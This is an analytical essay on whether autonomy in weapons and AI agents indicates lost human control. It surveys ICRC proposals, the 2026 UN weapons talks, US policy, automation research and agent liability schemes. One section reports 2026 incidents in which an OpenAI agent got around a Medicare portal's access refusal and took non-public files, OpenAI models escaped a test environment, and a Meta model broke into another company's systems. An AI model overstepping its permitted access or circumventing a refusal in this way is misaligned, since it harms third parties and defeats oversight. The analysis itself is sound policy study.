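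This is a good objection to the ICRC's division between technical tasks and legal judgements, but a weaker one to the limits the ICRC wants. If the enemy's air-defence radars are the only radars in the area, the machine has little to verify, because anything it can strike is a lawful target. The user depends more on the machine's checks when there are more other objects in the area. Sari would allow people to delegate those checks only if they can anticipate how the system will do them and account for the result afterwards. So Sari and the ICRC disagree about who judges the target, but both make lawful use depend on predictability.

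### Supervised air defence and landmines

The definition puts a warship's missile-defence gun in the same category as a landmine because both select targets by themselves. Autonomy in targeting therefore does not distinguish between two weapons with very different records.

According to the ICRC, militaries typically aim air-defence systems at objects such as missiles and aircraft, use them at sea or around bases where there are fewer civilians, and mostly switch on the autonomous mode for limited periods. An operator watches in real time and can cancel or suspend an attack. A landmine, by contrast, may stay active for years with nobody watching, and it reacts to farmers and soldiers alike.

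The ICRC's 2019 report offers terms that help explain the difference. It separates reliability, meaning how often a system fails, from predictability, which can mean knowing either how a system works or what the outcome will be. A mine works about as predictably as any weapon, because it explodes when someone steps on it, but its outcome is highly unpredictable because nobody knows who that will be. High reliability makes this worse, since a mine that never fails will also explode whenever a child steps on it.

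The outcomes of using any autonomous weapon are somewhat unpredictable because its surroundings trigger it. According to the 2019 report, machine learning makes the process unpredictable too, because the user may not know how the software arrives at its output. Limits on time, area and targets mainly make outcomes more predictable. They don't make the software easier to understand, but they can make its errors matter less.

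Supervision is the other difference. According to the report, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link. These closely match the three probabilities in the earlier formula for averting harm. A soldier who has buried a mine and left has none of them. A ship's crew has all of them in principle, but a fast missile leaves very little time, and the ICRC warns that operators may trust the machine too much, lose track of the situation or feel less responsible for the result. Because almost all current systems combine supervision with tight limits on their use, existing practice provides little evidence of how much protection supervision provides by itself.

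### Three kinds of control

The 2019 report urged states to agree on the type and degree of human control that weapons require, without going into much detail on what this would involve. In June 2020, the ICRC and SIPRI jointly published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in which Boulanin, Davison and colleagues sorted the practical measures into three kinds:

- **Controls on the weapon's parameters of use:** limits on its targets and tasks, on how long and over what area it operates, and on its effects, together with ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely.
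- **Controls on the environment:** using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it is active.
- **Controls through human-machine interaction:** arrangements that let people supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

Most measures of the first two kinds are limits that people set before use, while the third kind is intervention during use. An army can set many limits without intervening at all. For example, it can fence and guard a minefield and use mines that stop working after a set period. Nobody approves or vetoes any explosion, but this minefield is likely to hurt far fewer civilians than an unmarked one whose mines last for decades.

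This is a problem for the reasoning that more autonomy means fewer interventions and therefore less control. A weapon that can strike only radars, for twenty minutes, over an empty desert still selects its targets without anyone's help, but these limits give its user more control without adding any interventions. If the limits count as reducing autonomy because they narrow the weapon's freedom of action, as the title of the 2020 report suggests, then "autonomy" means something closer to the absence of control and cannot serve as independent evidence of that absence.

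### What the ICRC would ban and what it would limit

In May 2021, the ICRC called for new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the rest. The October 2025 paper gives the legal reasoning.

The ban on unpredictable weapons builds on an existing legal prohibition of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Users either cannot direct such weapons at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC reasons that if a weapon's design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, they cannot direct it, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing".

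The ICRC is especially worried about machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after an attack has begun. The weapon could then apply force in circumstances and ways that the user did not foresee. Complex swarms raise a similar problem because their members can interact to produce behaviour that nobody designed, which a commander could predict only in terms of probabilities. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such weapons, and concludes that they would likely be indiscriminate by nature. If that is right, existing law already forbids them, and a treaty would mainly make the ban explicit.

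This part of the argument concerns adaptiveness, so it does not cover a weapon whose developer trained its image-recognition software and then froze it. Such a weapon might still be too opaque, but the ICRC's wording on this is inconsistent. In one passage it would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, and in another it writes "and". Engineers might test a frozen network until they could predict its performance fairly well in a given setting, without being able to explain any of its outputs. If users must be able to explain the weapon as well as predict it, the ban would cover many more systems.

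The proposed ban on anti-personnel systems rests more on the unpredictability of people. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look similar to one about to raise it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps legal protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the act lasts. A target profile can't include these motives. A soldier can also gain protection within seconds by being wounded. The ICRC adds that large-scale use of a weapon that can't recognise surrender or injury could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors.

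This ban would still cover a simple weapon that never malfunctioned. The ICRC acknowledges that people also find such judgements hard, but argues that they depend on context and cannot be reduced to a formula. Better AI may weaken that claim, but it would not change the other premise, that the user doesn't know who the weapon will strike.

The ICRC would allow the remaining autonomous weapons under four sets of limits:

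- Users could aim them only at military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships.
- Users would have to restrict how long, how widely and on what scale they operate.
- Users could activate them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- People would have to be able to supervise them effectively, intervene in time and deactivate them, or the weapons would have to destroy or neutralise themselves where necessary.

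This list includes no maximum level of autonomy. Autonomy determines whether the rules cover a weapon, and how they apply depends on predictability, targets and circumstances.

The ICRC points to the treaties on landmines and blinding lasers as evidence that states can agree on such bans. The laser ban is the more encouraging precedent, because states adopted it before armies had widely used the weapons. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines came after the mines had already done damage, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently withdrawn from it because of the threat from Russia.

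### What states agreed in September 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days in total to write "elements" of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

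The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 was fairly close to the ICRC's position. It would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It also said that states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning", and that people can deactivate the weapon in time or it can neutralise itself. The draft did not ban anti-personnel systems.

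The wording on predictability became stronger during the summer and then disappeared. The December draft did not use the word "predictable", but its clauses on foreseeable effects had much the same purpose. By July, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC urged states to keep this text but objected that they had dropped the December draft's restriction to military targets.

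The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft on 3 September, with a day and a half left. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that morning's session, he had deleted a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that they cannot use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as predictability, reliability and traceability.

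The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed stopping the clock. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, delegates described what the report had kept and dropped. The table compares the December draft with their accounts.

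| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibited use of the weapon | Brazil and the ICRC said the specific ban was gone; the chair said people must still be able to understand the anticipated effects |
| Self-modification | States should prevent significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention | Norway and France listed this limit as missing |
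| Deactivation | States should ensure timely deactivation or self-neutralisation | No state named it among the losses |
| Restriction to military targets | Included | Already gone from the July draft |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed on 3 September |
| Legal review after modification | Included | Ireland and France said it was missing |
| Human judgement and control | Needed for lawful use | Kept |
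| Accountability | Stays with people | Kept |

The evidence on deactivation is weak because Norway and others gave only examples of what had been removed. Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba regretted the loss of the wording on predictability and reliability. Brazil said every earlier version had included it, but the December draft did not. The clause on self-modification may have been removed very late, since Türkiye was still explaining on the afternoon of 4 September how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters.

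These deletions do not make any unlawful weapon lawful. As Panama emphasised, the general ban on indiscriminate weapons still applies. The experts reached consensus on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on the general need for human control, but they dropped much of the text that would have let anyone check for that control. The lost detail would have helped a government or manufacturer work out whether a particular weapon falls under the ban. In Norway's view, states still have to determine the limits of acceptable autonomy.

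According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair put on record, hours before the experts adopted the report, that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of". The chair added that the group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. In the terms used earlier, the definition is closer to a weapon's ability to work alone than to the autonomy its users grant it. An air-defence gun with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to meet the definition even when its crew approves every shot.

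Defining weapons by capability has practical advantages. Inspectors can examine a capability, whereas public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). An army also can't escape the definition by assigning someone to press a button. However, the definition reveals even less about actual human control than a measure of autonomy in use would.

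The chair added an exclusion for weapons that engage only a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon still falls within the definition if the attackers only specify a category, such as "tanks", and leave the weapon to find members of it. This fits the ICRC's reasoning, because attackers know much more about what they will hit when they have identified the targets themselves.

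### The Review Conference and its opponents

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November 2026. The parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiating an instrument the month before.

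As part of the compromise, the parties settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

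Russia had given its reasons at the September preparatory meeting, where it said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for additional preventive bans or restrictions. It also claimed, without offering evidence in its statement, that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harmful effects of using force. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law but wants each state to decide what form that control takes, so a rule on those terms would leave every government to judge its own weapons.

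The United States sounded more favourable in September, praising the new definition and the text on human judgement. It said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily share their practices. Its preference for existing law goes back at least to 2018, when it argued in working papers that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians.

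Those papers also explain why American officials prefer the phrase "human judgment" to "human control". An operator might control every function of a weapon but approve its suggestions by reflex, with hardly any judgement, and a commander might use careful judgement in deciding to launch a weapon that then operates alone. The distinction is reasonable and resembles the ICRC's insistence on human judgement at activation. But judgement is even harder for an outsider to verify than control, because it happens in someone's head.

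Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, joined the September consensus on conditions it set out hours before the adoption. It said that the report creates no new legal obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, and it did not want the report to imply that those rules bind it. It also did not want "control" to mean constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and it wanted to keep autonomous functions such as navigation and self-protection within limits that people have authorised. Finally, it wanted to protect its arms industry from having to share source code or training data.

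That last condition is relevant to predictability. Outsiders who can't see the code or the data have to rely on tests, and governments are unlikely to publish test results for their newest weapons.

### The American directive

The United States has its own detailed rules, in Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) cites the revised version.

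The directive defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does, and includes those an operator supervises and can override. It treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets an operator has selected. The exclusion the UN chair described in September 2026 makes a very similar distinction.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, and it must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commanders intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

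The directive uses autonomy mainly to decide how much internal review a weapon gets. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, when the attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The directive therefore considers autonomy first, but supervision, targets and setting can exempt an autonomous weapon from this review. The ICRC likewise looks beyond autonomy to these factors when it contrasts air defence with mines.

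The ICRC and the directive differ most on weapons that could target people and weapons that are hard to predict. The ICRC would ban both kinds. The directive bans no category of autonomous weapon and relies instead on legal review, testing and the judgement of senior officials. It calls for new testing when a system changes, including through machine learning. A strict reading would rule out much learning during an attack, because nobody can retest a weapon between shots, but this is not explicit in the directive.

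The directive is also internal policy, so it binds less firmly than a treaty would. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the whole directive without asking Congress or other countries.

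## The case for treating autonomy as a sign of lost control

Defenders of the proxy argue that autonomy takes away what people need to stay in control, though they don't equate autonomy with lost control. Someone who no longer approves each action has fewer chances to catch a mistake, and may have too little time to stop a fast machine. After months of only watching, that person may also have lost the skill to take over. Defenders also argue that the proxy is practical, because before a system harms anyone, a regulator can find out how much autonomy it will have.

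### Fewer chances to catch an error

Suppose an agent makes an error early in a long task, the error stays visible at three later approvals, and the approver has a 30% chance of spotting it each time. The chance of catching it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the company keeps only one of the three approvals, the chance falls to 30%. This calculation overstates the benefit of the extra approvals because it treats them as independent, and someone who overlooked an error once will often overlook it again. But even a poor approver catches some errors, so removing approvals reduces control unless the company adds another safeguard.

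Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apply this reasoning to AI agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They grade agents by how much the underlying model determines what a program does.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
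| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people hand over, the greater the risk to people. They reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and news about agents, and listed 14 values that agents might serve or harm. For nine of these, including safety, security and privacy, they judge that risk grows with autonomy. For the other five, such as efficiency and equity, they expect both benefits and risks.

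On safety, they argue that steps which look harmless one at a time can combine into something dangerous, and that an agent can create new processes outside the guardrails people have set. On security, they point out that at the first four levels developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code may open a breach that no developer foresaw. They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, but that semi-autonomous ones can be worth the risk.

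All of this is reasoned judgement, without measurements of harm at different levels of autonomy. The scale also assumes part of the conclusion, because it describes each level by how much control people have given up. It defines full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes code on a sealed computer with no internet connection would arguably not qualify, because its owner has constrained it. So the danger at the top of the scale comes from a lack of limits on the agent as well as a lack of human approval.

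Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good argument for keeping people between a warning and a launch. But those people could check the alarm against other systems, while many people who approve an AI system's actions see only what that system shows them.

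### Foreseeability and speed

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) had earlier linked autonomy to two legal problems, foreseeability and control. Scherer calls a machine autonomous if it acts without direct human instruction, on information it gathers and analyses itself.

Foreseeability matters because negligence law generally holds people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. Scherer's examples of unforeseen behaviour are chess programs, which make moves that break human rules of thumb, and C-Path, a machine-learning program that studied breast cancer tissue. C-Path found that the supporting tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical thought. Developers want surprises like this, so they may intend a system to act in unforeseen ways without intending any particular act.

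If the system also keeps learning after sale, its behaviour depends partly on experiences that no designer can predict. A court might treat those experiences as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees the original wrongdoer from liability, and the victim might get nothing. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that American courts should resist this. Developers could otherwise escape liability just because the path from their agent to the injury was new or complicated.

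Scherer's examples don't illustrate autonomy very well. C-Path did not treat patients, and its finding would have been just as surprising if a pathologist had approved every step of the analysis. This half of Scherer's argument is about unpredictability, which people who attribute the loss of control to learning can cite at least as easily.

The half about control has more to do with autonomy. Scherer lists several causes of lost control, including malfunctions, security breaches, bad programming and the speed of computers. A loss of "local" control means the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, while a loss of "general" control means nobody can. If a broker can't stop its own trading program but the stock exchange can, only local control is lost.

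Speed is the clearest example of how autonomy can reduce human control. Trading programs can act within nanoseconds, far too fast for anyone to intervene. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, their interaction helped send American share prices plunging, and most of the loss reversed within about half an hour. In the earlier formula for averting harm, the chance of acting in time was close to zero for any individual trade. Requiring a person to approve each trade makes the program wait, but without that requirement supervisors have only as much time as the program's speed leaves them.

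Scherer notes that bad trades can be reversed, at least in theory, which may not be true of mistakes in other industries. Scherer proposed a new agency to certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability, while those responsible for uncertified systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. This remedy does not rank systems by autonomy.

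### What happens to people who only watch

An operator who has plenty of time to intervene may still lack the skill to do it well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over, but monitoring erodes the skills needed to take over. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with few actions, but after a long spell of monitoring, the same operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

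Operators also lose their sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge reports that in manually run plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but a monitor who suddenly has to act doesn't have that time.

People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Having them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than people do, no operator can check those decisions in real time.

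Bainbridge argues from earlier studies rather than a new experiment, and few of her remedies require less autonomy. Her remedies include automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, a short period of manual control in every shift, and practice on simulators. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. She says engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable.

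Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of this. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The researchers varied how much control participants kept, and then the program failed. The amount of control made a large difference to how well participants understood the situation, which Endsley and Kiris attributed mostly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers. Where participants understood the situation less well, they also took longer to decide after the failure.

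A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions and correlated the rankings. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
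| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that operators report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helps while it works but does harm when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the farther it falls. Endsley and Kiris's experiment fits the pattern strongly, with automation correlating at −0.84 with both performance after failure and awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) is an exception. Its data showed almost no correlation between automation and performance after failure (+0.03), and awareness improved with automation (+0.60).

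The meta-analysis divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It also suggests that performance after a failure drops most when automation crosses from analysing information to choosing actions. In medicine, this is the boundary between software that suggests a diagnosis and software that recommends a treatment. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after failure was −0.90.

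There is reason to be cautious about that number. The results that Onnasch and colleagues list for each experiment suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. They also found the boundary by searching the data afterwards, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a confirmed result.

If the boundary is real, it helps defenders of the proxy less than it first appears to, because it lies before the point at which the machine can act without permission. A doctor who approves every treatment the software recommends is already past it, although the software has almost no autonomy. People may therefore start to lose the ability to take over well before a rule based on autonomy would apply.

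*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested an arrangement on the safer side of the boundary, in which the computer found and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation, and the paper recommends that pilots keep the final decision. The result concerns alertness, though, and doesn't show how often a pilot would catch a wrongly identified target.

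Laboratory results like these may not carry over to real workplaces. In 14 of the 18 pooled experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, doubt that such data can be used to predict how people will perform in complex systems, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable. The experiments also measured how well people did the whole task by hand after the automation broke down, which is quite demanding. A clerk who only has to cancel a suspicious payment needs much less skill than a pilot who has to land the plane.

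### Liability that follows autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, uses the case for the proxy to propose who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. It sorts agents into five levels based on how broad their tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how they act, and which outside tools and environments they can reach.

At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and liability stays mostly with the user. At level 5, it pursues open-ended goals with minimal human intervention, and developers bear more of the liability. Interface is less clear about levels 3 and 4. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at these levels, but in its main text, the user of a level 3 agent is still in charge. "Developers" includes both the company that trained the model and those that built the software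 around it. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible, so that victims don't have to work out which was at fault.

The idea is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. For levels 1 to 3, Interface thinks ordinary negligence is enough. Level 5 might justify strict liability, and level 4 might too, depending on checks such as limits on the websites an agent can use or a required sign-off for payments. A developer could then reduce its legal risk by building in such checks, so the classification would encourage developers to give users control as well as record how much users have.

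But if less control always meant less liability, a user could launch a highly autonomous agent carelessly and leave the developer to pay for the damage. Interface therefore wants users to keep a duty of care when they choose, deploy and oversee an agent. This is sensible, but it means an agent's autonomy isn't enough to determine who is liable.

Interface models the proposal mainly on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, although that law uses a single test instead of levels. The Act also protects users only in authorised vehicles. No comparable authorisation exists for AI agents, as Interface acknowledges, so their users have less assurance that handing over control is safe.

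Interface also concedes that measuring an agent's autonomy is an open research problem, because the result depends on the agent's tools, its interface and how closely people supervise it. This weakens the claim that autonomy is easy to observe. An inspector can still check fairly easily whether a person approves each payment, but it is harder to decide whether an agent belongs at level 3 or level 4, and under this proposal a lot of money could depend on that decision.

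### OpenAI's agents as a test

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its agents had done things the company did not intend. The best known involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, in June OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation of the agent's capabilities. A Medicare statistics portal denied the agent some of the information, and the agent got around the restrictions. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

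The direct harm was small. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual private data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. The response was slow. TechRadar dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery by OpenAI to 11 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, OpenAI notified the Australian agency that runs the portal by emailing a public mailbox.

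Defenders of the proxy can easily explain this. If a person had needed to approve the step that got around the block, they would have had a chance to refuse. Instead, OpenAI noticed nothing for almost eight weeks. The chance of noticing in time, the first factor in the formula, was effectively zero, so even a perfect stop button would not have helped.

Excessive access explains the breach about as well. If OpenAI had run the evaluation on saved copies of web pages, the same agent with the same autonomy could not have reached the portal. A case at Meta supports this explanation more directly. NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'* reports that a Meta model undergoing a security test broke into the systems of another company. A mistake in the test's configuration had given the model a connection to the internet that nobody intended. Without that access, the model could not have reached the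 other company.

But agents can widen their own access. OpenAI said in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Defenders of using autonomy as a proxy can fairly reply that limits on access are less dependable when nobody is watching the agent.

The Medicare breach seems to have required both autonomy and access, but it also depended on a weakness in the portal and on the agent continuing after a refusal. A more cautious agent with the same autonomy and internet access would have reported that it couldn't find the figures.

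*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) offers a way to combine the two explanations. It uses "agency" for what an agent can perceive and affect, and argues that agency should shrink as autonomy grows, because people then have fewer chances to correct errors. On this view, OpenAI could have let the agent work alone or let it use live government websites, but doing both required more confidence in the agent than was justified.

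None of these cases shows that risk rises with autonomy, because there is nothing to compare them with. According to ITPro, OpenAI revealed six other instances of misbehaviour the week before the Medicare breach became public. But estimating the risk would also require knowing how many agents ran without trouble and how often agents under closer supervision tried the same things. The Medicare case does support the claim about timing. An inspector could have learned before the evaluation began that the agent would act without step-by-step approval, whereas OpenAI discovered the weakness in its monitoring only afterwards.

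### Right often enough

Defenders can accept counterexamples such as the harmless thermostat. They reply that every proxy gives the wrong result in some cases, and that autonomy only has to indicate lost control often enough to be worth the small effort of using it as a test.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a tool for companies that relies on autonomy in roughly this way. The tool scores an agent on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the systems it can reach and whether people can undo its actions. It separately places the agent on a five-level autonomy scale borrowed from Feng and colleagues. The tool rates any agent at the top level as high-risk, whatever its other scores. A high score on any one of the twelve dimensions has the same effect, so the tool can also catch dangerous agents with little autonomy.

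The drawback of treating autonomy as a sign of lost control is that it classifies too many systems as high-risk. Safin and Balta describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. They consider it viable even under strict rules because it can only read outside sources and can't change any official record. Under ARC, its autonomy alone would put it in the high-risk tier, where the recommended controls include third-party validation.

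Whether such mistakes are acceptable depends on what they cost. The proxy is the better choice if

$$C_{\text{proxy}} + E_{\text{proxy}} < C_{\text{direct}} + E_{\text{direct}}$$

where *C* is the cost of checking the systems and *E* is the cost of the resulting mistakes. Suppose a regulator has to sort 1,000 systems, of which people control 200 badly. Checking autonomy costs €1,000 per system, or €1 million in total. It misses 50 of the 200 and wrongly flags 100 of the other 800, whose owners each spend €100,000 on precautions they didn't need. Assessing control directly costs €50,000 per system, or €50 million, and makes no mistakes. All these figures are invented.

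The proxy then costs €11 million plus the harm from the 50 missed systems. It is the better choice if a missed system does less than €780,000 of damage on average. That seems likely for software that sorts customer complaints, but not for software that doses patients or runs a power grid, where people most want a sign of lost control.

Defenders of the proxy can object that direct assessment will make mistakes too, and there is some evidence for this. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on four safety tests and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is no better than chance. The tests measure how safely agents behave rather than how well people control them, but the result suggests that a regulator can't simply buy an accurate alternative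 to the proxy. If direct assessment in the example missed 20 of the 200 badly controlled systems, the proxy would be the better choice as long as each missed system caused no more than €1.3 million of damage.

So the defenders' reply depends on error rates, which none of the works discussed here estimates for autonomy. If companies evaded the rule by appointing human approvers who sign off on everything, and the number of missed systems in the original example doubled from 50 to 100, the limit would fall from €780,000 to €390,000.

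## The case that autonomy and control vary separately

Several researchers who study how people work with machines argue that control depends on how people design and limit a system, so one that acts alone may be easier to control than one that needs constant help. Defenders of the proxy assume that people usually lose control as machines gain autonomy, which these researchers call a false choice.

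### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers don't have to choose between automation and human control. He traces this false choice to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea vehicles. The scale is a single line from human control to full automation, so a designer can add automation only by giving up control. Shneiderman, who had repeated this idea in a textbook, replaces the line with two axes, one for human control and one for automation, and finds familiar machines in all four quadrants.

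| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle | Lift |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap | Airbag |

Lift passengers choose the floor and can follow the lift's progress on a display. The machinery operates the doors and coordinates several lifts, and firefighters can override it. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could react, so Shneiderman wants people to rely on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring across many vehicles.

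A comparison of four ways to give patients pain relief is fairer, because they all do the same job. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation or human control. A more automated machine chooses the dose from the time of day and body sensors, although the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets patients squeeze a trigger for more, but locks it for 6 to 10 minutes after each dose and caps the total over a few hours. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to set safe doses, and adds a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of devices. It gives patients more control than the second design and is more automated than the third. But the comparison is only a sketch, with no data on how often each design would give the wrong dose.

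The two axes also don't quite match the terms of the dispute about regulation. Shneiderman's automation axis reflects how sophisticated a machine is as well as how freely it acts. Shneiderman puts the mousetrap and the landmine in the quadrant for low automation and low control, but both go off without human intervention. If that is what autonomy means, they belong with the airbag. A better example of low autonomy and low control would be a program that reads X-rays for doctors who no longer look at the images themselves.

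Shneiderman also uses "control" differently, mostly to mean a user's power to steer a machine, so people can have too much of it. Aircraft designers, for example, stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. This takes power away from the pilot but gives people more control over harm.

Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention the system, and Boeing did not train pilots to override it. Documenting the system and training pilots to override it would have given them more control without making the system any less automated. This is the strongest part of Shneiderman's case, and it holds however mousetraps are classified. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise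 lists over-automation and over-control as separate failures with different risks.

### Objections to a single scale

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, rejected levels of autonomy for military drones and robots in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many studies of such levels funded by the Defense Department. It called the levels "counter-productive" for design because they focused designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. The levels also wrongly implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete levels and that a vehicle can stay at one level for an entire mission.

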